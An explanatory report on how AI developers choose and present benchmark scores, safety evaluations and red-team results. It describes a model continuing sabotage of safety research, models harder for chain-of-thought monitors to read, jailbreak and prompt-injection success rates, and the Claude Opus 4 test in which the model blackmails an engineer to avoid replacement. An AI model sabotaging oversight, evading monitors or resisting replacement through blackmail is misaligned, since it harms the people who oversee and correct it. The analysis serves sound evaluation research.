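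The tasks may also have changed between versions, so the harness may not explain the whole swing. But Grok lost 9 points from the change, while Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each gained about 3 and Anthropic's Fable gained 4. This suggests that Grok depended more than its rivals on having its own harness. The 62% is more useful to a customer who will use Grok in that harness, and the 53% is more useful to someone who plans to put the model into different software.

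SpaceXAI published both results, and its first chart included models that beat Grok. So this is a mild case, in which the company chose what to emphasise but a careful reader could find the rest.

The announcement has two versions, both dated 8 July. Only one also includes the SWE Marathon benchmark, on which Grok came first with 29%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 26% and Fable at 24%. It is unclear from the two versions which was published first, so SpaceXAI may have removed one of its best results, or it may have added the result later and made the comparison more flattering after publication.

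Cursor's decision to leave out its own benchmark is a clearer example of an omission that helped readers. CursorBench uses tasks from real programming sessions, and an old copy of Cursor's code had accidentally ended up in Grok's training data, so the model's score might have looked too good. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* therefore omits CursorBench and explains in a footnote that the model had an advantage of unknown size. The caption on a product page, Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, still lists CursorBench among the results, perhaps because an earlier chart included it.

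Cursor still lists Grok 4.5 on its public leaderboard for CursorBench 3.2, in seventh place with 66.7%, marked with an asterisk and a note about the training data. That is 4.4 points above the best score for Opus 4.8. Readers can't subtract the advantage because Cursor doesn't know how large it was, but they can ignore the result. When the companies later released Grok 4.7, Cursor reported 48.6% on a revised benchmark, CursorBench 4.1. The lower score doesn't mean the newer model is worse, because the tests are different.

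### Four coding scores in one week

At the start of September 2026, four companies released models within a few days of each other and all reported scores on DeepSWE. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, collected the figures:

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE score at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
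| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

Each company tested its own model, so these results don't come from a single experiment, even though they look like places on a leaderboard. The companies' harnesses and settings sometimes differed, and they only partly disclosed how. Marie cites an earlier study in which researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points just by improving the software around the model.

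Only 8 points separate the top and bottom of the September table. Changing the DeepSWE version and harness in July had moved Grok 4.5 by 12 points relative to Opus 4.8. The September scores are therefore weak evidence that Meta's model was better at programming than Anthropic's, and almost no evidence about the order of the top three.

The companies' claims did not match the scores in the table. OpenAI called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", although Muse Spark had the higher DeepSWE score. OpenAI could fairly reply that DeepSWE does not measure all of software engineering, but then its claim depends on which other benchmarks a reader should count, and OpenAI chose those too.

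Developers take rivals' scores from several sources. In its evaluation of Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google DeepMind used other companies' self-reported results and ran the tests itself only when it could find no published score. Marie found that, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google took competitors' DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's leaderboard and one score for Anthropic's Opus 5 from Anthropic's announcement that same week. Several rows in OpenAI's table for Astra repeat Anthropic's comparison figures exactly.

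Copying a published score is often fairer than rerunning a rival's model badly. But a company can spend weeks finding the best settings for its own model and then compare the result with an older or less carefully tuned one. That would favour the newest model in every company's announcements.

Meta has tried to err in its rivals' favor. For the first Muse Spark, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes giving each rival model the higher of its developer's published score and the score Meta got by running it. This slightly inflates rivals' results, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high. For coding and similar tasks, Meta mostly relied on the rivals' own figures. According to Tenten, a developer blog, Meta again used rivals' highest comparable scores when evaluating Muse Spark 1.3, but warned that its settings for their models might not be optimal.

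The published tables only partly fit that rule. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, Anthropic reported a score of 26.9% for its own model, Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. But on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Meta reported 68.3% for Opus 5, although Anthropic had reported 75.4%. Meta may not have considered Anthropic's figure comparable, or may have prepared its table before seeing it. Gaps this large probably come from differences in benchmark version, tools or scoring, so neither company's scores are necessarily wrong.

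Developers also choose which competitors to include. The table on Meta's *Muse Spark* page compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, but not with GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1. Muse Spark and the two omitted models came out in the same week, which is enough to explain the omission, but a customer who read the page a month later would have seen Muse Spark compared with models that its rivals had already replaced. The table also includes Meta's internal instruction-following index, which outsiders can't rerun.

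A company can also change the harness between generations of its own models. The Next Web reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. In *GPT-6 Astra*, a forum thread started by kibae, one commenter quoted an estimate from the scorecard that Sol would have scored about 30% in the newer harness. If the quotation is right, Astra was still a large improvement, but about a quarter of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

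### Accurate scores in a selective set

Developers have a lot of room for choice, but others who run the same tests mostly get similar scores. Epoch AI compared eight models' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own results.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
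| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% |

None of the differences between developers' published scores and Epoch AI's was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. The largest gap in a developer's favour was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. Mistral's published score was lower than Epoch AI's, though it came from an outside tester whose result Mistral had endorsed.

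The comparison could not have detected a small exaggeration. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a published score had to differ from Epoch AI's by about 4 to 6 points for the difference to be significant. Six of the seven self-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. That gap could easily be chance, or it could reflect slightly better settings. It is far too small to support the idea that companies invent their results.

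A developer would also be foolish to exaggerate its GPQA Diamond score, because the benchmark is popular and outsiders can run it themselves. In Baack and colleagues' data, it was the second most popular benchmark overall and the most popular among Western developers. Epoch AI compared scores for only one model per company, and only on GPQA Diamond, so its comparison can't show that scores on rarely used or internal benchmarks are equally reliable.

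The set of published scores could still be selective even if every score were reproducible. Anyone who reran the eight benchmarks in Larch's table would get the same scores, apart from some noise, but would learn nothing about the twelve benchmarks that Larch's developer left out.

Meta's reported GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick matched Epoch AI's to within noise. In the same month, Maverick ranked second on Arena, but with a version that the public couldn't use. A reader who had verified the GPQA score would have had no reason to doubt the Arena ranking.

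Chan made a similar distinction in 2024 between the specific claims in a press release, which are "almost always correct", and the headline, which is often misleading. One example was Google's PaLM, which scored 69.6% on a broad test of knowledge, against 65% for an older OpenAI model. The comparison was accurate, and PaLM was better in most subjects. But the OpenAI model was much better at programming and mathematics, and telling it to reason step by step improved its results, while the same instruction often made PaLM's worse. People came to prefer the OpenAI model for most purposes.

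## Which safety evaluations are published, and which are missing?

Outsiders know most of the tests behind capability scores and can often rerun them. Developers' safety results mostly come from tests they designed themselves, so a missing result is harder to notice.

### Few shared safety benchmarks

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes an annual survey of the field called the AI Index. One chapter, *Responsible AI* (2026), records which benchmark results the developers of seven leading models had reported. It covers nine well-known capability benchmarks and nine "responsible AI" benchmarks, which test for things such as bias, hacking, truthfulness and resistance to misuse.

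| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers filled 36 of the 63 capability cells (57%) and five of the 63 responsible-AI cells (8%).

Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers run internal safety evaluations and red-teaming but rarely report them on a common set of benchmarks, so an empty cell doesn't show that a model went untested. The count also depends on which nine benchmarks the researchers chose. GPT-5.2's only entry is for StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safety rules). According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company then replaced its StrongREJECT-based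 test with a harder one, in which the attacker adapts over several turns. An updated table could therefore show OpenAI reporting less because it had switched to a more thorough test.

Published safety results are hard to compare across developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish results on long conversations about self-harm, but they use different conversations and grading rules, so readers can't tell from the scores which company's model is safer. Some of this variation is hard to avoid, since a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for a medical one. Resistance to jailbreaks is easier to standardise, but developers vary widely in how they report that too. Independent evaluators such as Epoch AI and Arena do little to fill the gap, because they mostly test reasoning, coding and mathematics.

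Companies have also become less open in general, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The 13 companies' scores cluster around 75, 35 and 15 (Stanford, 2025), with IBM scoring highest.

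The fall is weak evidence about safety evaluations. The Index also covers training data, computing power and how people use a model after release, and companies were most secretive about those. The 2025 edition changed the criteria and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. A company that doesn't submit its own report could also lose points for information it would have been willing to give. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including IBM, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own reports, while the Index team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

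### The system cards of autumn 2026

The newest system cards contain more bad news, but they still have gaps. Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another program can read this "chain of thought" to catch a model that is planning something harmful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) examines whether what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October was enough for outsiders to tell if this monitoring still worked.

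They looked for five kinds of information:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the model's design
- how easily a human can follow the reasoning
- whether it reflects what the model actually computed
- how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses
- how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

No developer reported all five, but at least one developer had reported each of them, so none is impractical to disclose.

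The companies did report some unflattering results. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", and Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models" in this respect. Press reports suggested that Astra's design lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Readers know that Astra is harder to monitor, but not why, or whether its successors will be harder still. They must also rely on the companies' private tests for most of these findings.

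### Models without a report of their own

Companies sometimes release a model before publishing any safety report. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an experimental model and published its first model card about three weeks later. The fuller version that outside researchers later assessed is dated 27 June. Google held that an experimental release didn't yet need a card. But people could already use the model without a report to help them decide whether they should, and critics had no report to draw on before the release.

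Other developers' safety reporting also had gaps. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI had launched its Deep Research tool with a "medium" risk rating and a promise to publish the details later. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for its R1 model. On weapons risks, Meta said little more than that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from Llama 3.1.

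GPT-5.4 Pro is a more disputed case. OpenAI released it on 5 March 2026 with capability scores, but the system card published that day covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, the standard version. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (SOTA means "state of the art"), Mahajan and a co-author (2026) wrote that they could find no public safety evaluation of Pro. They argued that it was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, such as biological research and hacking. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

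They noticed the gap during another project, when they spent $6,000 accidentally running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the standard GPT-5.2. Pro did much better, so they looked for OpenAI's own safety results to check against and found that Pro had no card either.

A commenter replied that Pro is probably the same model with more computation. It seems to run several lines of reasoning and pick the best, and anyone could build something similar around the standard version. The commenter argued that a model is only safe to release if it is safe with such software around it, so the standard model's safety tests should also cover Pro.

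Mahajan and the co-author accepted the technical point and corrected their article, adding that the practice went back at least to o3-pro. They kept their conclusion because users get the whole system and OpenAI charges much more for Pro because of its better results. They also cited GPT-5 as a precedent, since OpenAI tested its Pro version on biology because extra computation could raise some scores and the standard model was already close to the company's "High" risk threshold.

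Results in the GPT-5.4 card show why extra attempts could matter. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.4 Thinking 11 long hacking challenges. Its average success rate was 11%, but it solved five of the 11 (45%), presumably at least once each. A system that always recognised its successful attempts would therefore score about 45%, roughly four times the average. Pro can't always tell which attempt worked, so its advantage would be smaller.

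The missing tests of Pro probably made little difference to the safeguards. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology and cybersecurity, so a higher score from Pro would have changed the category only if it had reached the next level, Critical. The gap matters more for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI ruled out High capability for the standard version. Mahajan and the co-author thought Pro was highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's other protections also apply to it.

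OpenAI at least explained in its later GPT-5.5 system card when it tests Pro separately, but readers still have to trust the company to judge where the difference matters.

### Scores without enough method

A developer can publish a score and leave out what readers need to interpret it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed available at the time.

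At least one of the three reports fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. None met the remaining seven. No developer gave an example question, described its elicitation in full, or said concretely which results would have changed its conclusion about the model's risk. A company that hasn't said beforehand which results would worry it can find a reassuring explanation for almost any score. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain how it would combine the results into a verdict.

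The three companies left out different things. On a virology test that all of them used, Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no margins of error. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other papers, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison flatters the model.)

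The virology test, in which models must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, also shows how a choice of format can hide progress. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which models must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

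A simplified example shows how the harder version can separate two models. Suppose each question lists five statements and the model must judge all five correctly. If it judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right with probability *q*^5. A model with *q* = 0.81 would score 35%, and one with *q* = 0.85 would score 44%, so a four-point improvement on each statement becomes a nine-point improvement on the test. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may already have reached the highest score the easier version could usefully measure.

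OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI was hiding anything. But anyone who compared the two scores of 59% would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI has since changed the format. In the GPT-5.4 card, it used a version with several correct answers and reported that every model beat the median expert's score of 22.1%.

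Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports and one kind of risk, and their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### Tests with and without safeguards

Readers also need to know whether safeguards were on during a test. Bowen and colleagues, of the research organisation FAR.AI, argue that developers should report dangerous capabilities without safeguards and then test again with them. A model that gives no useful help with a chemical weapon may lack the knowledge or may be refusing to share it. In the second case, the model becomes dangerous if someone gets around the refusal or steals the model.

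They demonstrated this with models that are now long outdated. They first asked questions about potentially hazardous chemistry that were mild enough not to trigger the models' safeguards, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
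| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

Anyone who saw only the first column would think GPT-4o and o1 were equally risky. Anyone who saw only the second would think o1 was much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was far less capable in chemistry and so could have revealed less if its safeguards failed. At the time, OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1, Anthropic had published only tests of versions that rarely refused, and Google had published only tests with safeguards on.

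For some risks, Anthropic now reports results for both the finished model and a version with reduced safety training. The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that such a version of Mythos 5 met 67.1% of the goals in a simulated campaign to discourage people from voting, while the finished model refused almost from the start.

Outsiders often can't repeat such a comparison. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, which pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that testers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got a refusal when they triggered the safeguards. They could count the refusal as a failure or let Opus 4.8 answer, and the resulting scores measure different things. Most outsiders couldn't test the model without those safeguards because Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 publicly.

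### Bad results below a good summary

A company can also publish its bad results but write a summary that makes them easy to miss. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, accused Anthropic of doing this in the June card. They compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. According to their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic disclosed several safety regressions, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Simula named three: Mythos 5 was more likely to compromise safety research, more vulnerable to prompt injection and worse at handling self-harm.

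The table gives the results from the card. Lower is better except in the last row.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model continued sabotage of safety research that had already begun | 14% | 2% | 1% |
| Browser attacks that succeeded, no safeguards | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| Browser attacks that succeeded, safeguards in use at launch | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Browser attacks that succeeded, updated safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0.08% |
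| Appropriate responses in long self-harm conversations | 54% | 70% | 61% |

Simula's criticism is strongest on prompt injection. In the summary, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 "broadly comparable" to the other two models and singles out its record result on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, where attackers with 100 tries succeeded 4.8% of the time, against 6.1% for Mythos Preview. But Claude models had been close to the maximum on that benchmark for several releases, and later in the card Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

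The summary leaves out the browser test, which used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. With the safeguards in use at launch, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 13 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8. Yet Anthropic describes Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's underlying model, as its "most robust generally-available model" against prompt injection. Updated safeguards stopped every attack, but Anthropic had not yet deployed them across its products.

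Simula misleadingly reports that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The figure comes from a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which each model received a record of itself already sabotaging a research task and had to continue from there. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, seven times the rate for Mythos Preview. When the institute gave it ordinary research tasks, it never compromised the research. Simula leaves out that condition, which makes the result sound much worse than it was.

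Anthropic gave the result less prominence than the institute might have liked. The opening summary doesn't mention it. The key findings on page 100 include the tendency but not the figures, and Anthropic says there that it does not consider the tendency entirely new or actively dangerous. The figures are on page 130, where the institute warns that the model might never encounter such a situation in real use, but on the next page the institute calls the increase "noteworthy".

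The self-harm result is a poor example of burying, because Anthropic admits "some regressions" in the opening summary. The evidence for a decline is also weaker than the scores of 54% and 70% suggest, because they have margins of error of 14 and 13 points. If these are 95% margins, like those elsewhere in the card, the 16-point difference has a margin of about 19 points and could be due to chance. However, Anthropic's experts also judged the new model slightly worse after reading its conversations.

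Anthropic adds in the summary that new instructions in the Claude app had largely dealt with the problem. Fable 5 gave appropriate responses 96% of the time in the app, but only 58% of the time without the instructions. Companies that build their own products on the model don't get those instructions automatically.

Anthropic also tried an unusual check for omissions. It gave Mythos Preview access to many internal staff discussions and asked whether the card's alignment section, which covers unwanted behaviour by the model itself, was misleading or left out important concerns. The model judged the section fair, but noted that it left out some problems Anthropic had found and fixed during development, and didn't explain why Anthropic had made choices it expected to worsen some results. Anthropic thought the review slightly too positive. The review is weak evidence in any case, since Anthropic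 trained the reviewer. It also didn't cover the sections on prompt injection and self-harm.

Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about test contamination and comparisons with other models.

### Dropping a test after a bad result

Developers also decide which safety tests to carry over from one system card to the next. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI ran 13 evaluations of how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. Results on two of them, Anti-Scheming and Memory, were substantially worse than for GPT-5. OpenAI said it would leave both evaluations out of future cards until it had fixed them.

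In the Memory test, the model received a hint, and the monitor had to detect whether the hint had influenced the model. In many cases, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint and the monitor flagged it, but a separate grader judged that the final answer hadn't changed, so the monitor's correct observation counted as a false alarm. In the Anti-Scheming test, the monitor and the grader often disagreed about what counted as misconduct. OpenAI thought these faults probably explained much of the decline, but said it couldn't fully rule out another explanation for the Memory result.

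These are good reasons to repair a test. But OpenAI described checking individual cases only for the two tests with bad results. The other 11 might have had faults too, including some that made the model look better than it was. A company that closely examines only the tests with disappointing results will remove errors that lowered its scores and leave in place errors that raised them.

OpenAI published the two results with an explanation, which was much better than omitting them from the start. Six months later, it reported the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, so it was still reporting bad news on the subject after dropping the tests.

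### Why a low score can be convenient

A developer nearly always wants a high score on a coding test, but it may want a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both set thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards. These safeguards cost money, delay the release and annoy customers whose harmless requests they block.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if its model, Larch, scores above 60% on a virology test. Larch's true score is 61%, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single run has a 37% chance of scoring below 60%. If the developer ran the test three times and reported only the lowest score, that chance would rise to 75%.

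The company could get a similar result without discarding anything, by putting little effort into elicitation. A badly written prompt hurts the developer on a coding benchmark, so its engineers have a reason to fix it, but on a virology test it makes the model look safer. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.4 card that its evaluations are a "lower bound for potential capabilities", and that better prompting or longer runs could reveal more. This is why the elicitation details missing from the three 2025 reports matter.

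A developer can also use high scores to advertise how powerful its model is. Anthropic opens its April 2026 card for Mythos Preview by describing "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks". It has offered the Mythos models to selected partners that defend important software, and those partners want a model that is good at finding ways to break in. A high hacking score therefore gives customers a reason to want the model, even though it also gives regulators a reason to worry. Skill at making biological weapons is much harder to sell, although drug companies do want a model that understands biology.

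Companies sometimes choose the inconvenient answer. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as High in cybersecurity even though it wasn't certain the model had the relevant abilities. This required relatively little new work, because OpenAI had already built safeguards of this kind for an earlier model. In the June card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological weapon, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Readers most need the unfavourable evidence in close cases like this, when the developer also has the strongest reason to play it down.

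Disclosing problems can also hurt a company. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI's admission that Astra was harder to monitor drew considerable scrutiny, including from a US senator. A company that had published nothing on the subject might have avoided it. The criticism didn't stop the release, however, so the harm from disclosure was limited.

### How much secrecy security can justify

Some of the missing information would help attackers. The cybersecurity section of the GPT-5.4 card summarizes a longer internal report, which OpenAI keeps private partly for this reason. Instructions for getting the best performance from a model on a bioweapons test could also help someone who wants to make such a weapon.

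Reed and colleagues accept these concerns but think developers can still disclose more. A company could publish one example question with the name of the pathogen removed, or show its full elicitation methods to an independent expert who then publicly confirms they were sound. Many of the details missing from the 2025 reports, such as the number of questions in a test, its margin of error and the average score of human experts, would not help anyone build a weapon.

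Companies also have reasons for secrecy that have nothing to do with security. Anthropic, when it asked Mythos Preview to review the alignment section, listed three kinds of information it didn't want to publish: commercially sensitive details, anything that drew attention to ways of misusing the model, and claims it hadn't confirmed well enough. Withholding unconfirmed claims is ordinary scientific caution, but it could still bias the published record. A new danger usually starts as an unconfirmed suspicion, so a strict standard of proof will exclude some true warnings along with the false ones.

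Independent testing only helps if the testers can publish what they find. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) recounts that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and that OpenAI defended its cuts as protecting confidential information. Removing trade secrets is reasonable, but a company that can also remove embarrassing results can choose which outside findings are published, just as it can with its own.

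## How are red-team results and alarming examples selected?

Red-teamers keep changing their approach until the model fails, so their results don't represent how it usually behaves. One failure proves that the model can fail in that way, but it is a poor guide to how often it will.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts working for the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak got the model to produce prohibited hacking content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. This proved that someone could beat the safeguards, but it didn't show how many attackers would manage to.

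Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much one result should change a reader's beliefs about a model. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to either 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000, and a tester tries 520. A reader who initially thought the two rates equally likely should put the chance of the higher rate at 44% if no answer is harmful and 61% if exactly one is. Neither result is strong evidence. If the two possible rates were instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, exactly one harmful answer would be evidence for the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to give about five.

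A single failure is much stronger evidence about whether the model can produce a harmful answer at all. If testers can reproduce the failure, the model almost certainly can. A few hundred harmless answers are very weak evidence that it can't.

### A success rate of 2% or 87%

Testers usually summarise red-teaming results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the model to misbehave. The figure depends heavily on how many tries count as one attack.

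Suppose each attack on a model called Larch has an independent 2% chance of working. An attacker with 100 tries will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. Larch's developer can truthfully report that the model resists 98% of attacks, and a critic that attackers with 100 tries get through 87% of the time. Which figure is more useful depends on the attacker. Someone who loses their account after three tries has only a 6% chance of success, while someone who can keep trying unnoticed will probably get in.

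Readers can't reliably calculate one figure from the other, because real attempts are rarely independent. If two of Larch's 100 safety rules always fail and the other 98 never do, the average success rate is 2% however many times an attacker tries each one. Repeated attempts raised the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6, but by less than independent attempts would have. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, a single attack on the model in a graphical computer interface worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 99% after 25. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts on the same model succeeded.

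Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how this can distort a comparison. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their new attack on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an older one. But they gave the new attack 392 tries at each harmful request and scored the older one on a single response. If each try has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 392 tries will work 98% of the time.

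The judge that decides whether an attack worked can also distort the measured success rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it makes different kinds of errors on the two systems, so attacks appear to succeed 60% of the time against one and 46% against the other.

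### Red-team results in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 gives success rates both per attempt and per scenario. The table shows its results for prompt injection. The extra safeguards are probes that look for hidden instructions and, for web browsing, a second filter that blocks dangerous actions.

| Test | Attacker | Tries per scenario | Successes without extra safeguards | Successes with them |
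|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 1,804 attacks from public competitions | 15 | 0.1% on the first try, 1.0% within 15 | not reported |
| Coding | Gray Swan's newer automated attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | Gray Swan's automated attacker | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
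| Web browsing | Professional red-teamers | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | none |

Anthropic could truthfully have advertised a success rate of 0.1% or of 95%. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic mentions only the test of known attacks, on which Fable 5.1 is its most robust model so far. Simula had criticised the June card for a similar emphasis. However, the attacker in the coding test had trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, which real attackers could not do. Fable 5.1 still did better on it than Fable 5 and Opus 5.

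The coding result could also support a claim of 0%. In that test, Fable 5.1's safeguards sent about 64% of the requests to the older Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. But the safeguards send requests that look like hacking to Opus 4.8, so the ones left for Fable 5.1 may have been easier to resist. Customers get the combined system, so the 57% is more relevant to them than the 0%.

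OpenAI uses different measures for different attacks in its GPT-6 Astra card. It tests jailbreaks with automated attackers and without its production safeguards. In the multi-turn version of this test, Astra passes only if it withstands every attack. For prompt injection, OpenAI instead reports the average rate of resisting attacks per query, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, this gain of less than four points would have cut an attacker's chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries from 98% to 19%.

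The choice of attacks can favour a new model too. In its launch material, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI explains that attackers wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to do worse. If the 91.5% comes from the same kind of test, part of the gap exists because the attackers targeted earlier models. Half of the card's prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so the model is less likely to have simply learned the test. Anthropic deals with the targeting problem by leaving out of its comparison any model that the competitors had targeted.

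Outside testers' results also depend on who counts them. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks of its safeguards against hacking. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that one was permitted use, six had produced no working exploit, and four had produced one only with help from a second model. The total is therefore 11, four or zero, depending on what counts as a break. Anthropic's explanation is detailed enough for readers to choose among these totals, but they can't check the transcripts.

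Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to keep its blocking safeguards on, so they can't independently measure how the model behaves with those safeguards off. In its account of this testing, Anthropic names the testers and gives the number of prompts they sent, but doesn't disclose how much control it had over what they could publish. Some outside findings do get published, including the UK institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

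### The blackmail scenario

Selection can also make a model look more dangerous. In the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic described giving Claude Opus 4 emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer". Willison, in the post *Agentic Misalignment*, called this one of the card's most entertaining details and was not surprised that it drew a lot of media attention.

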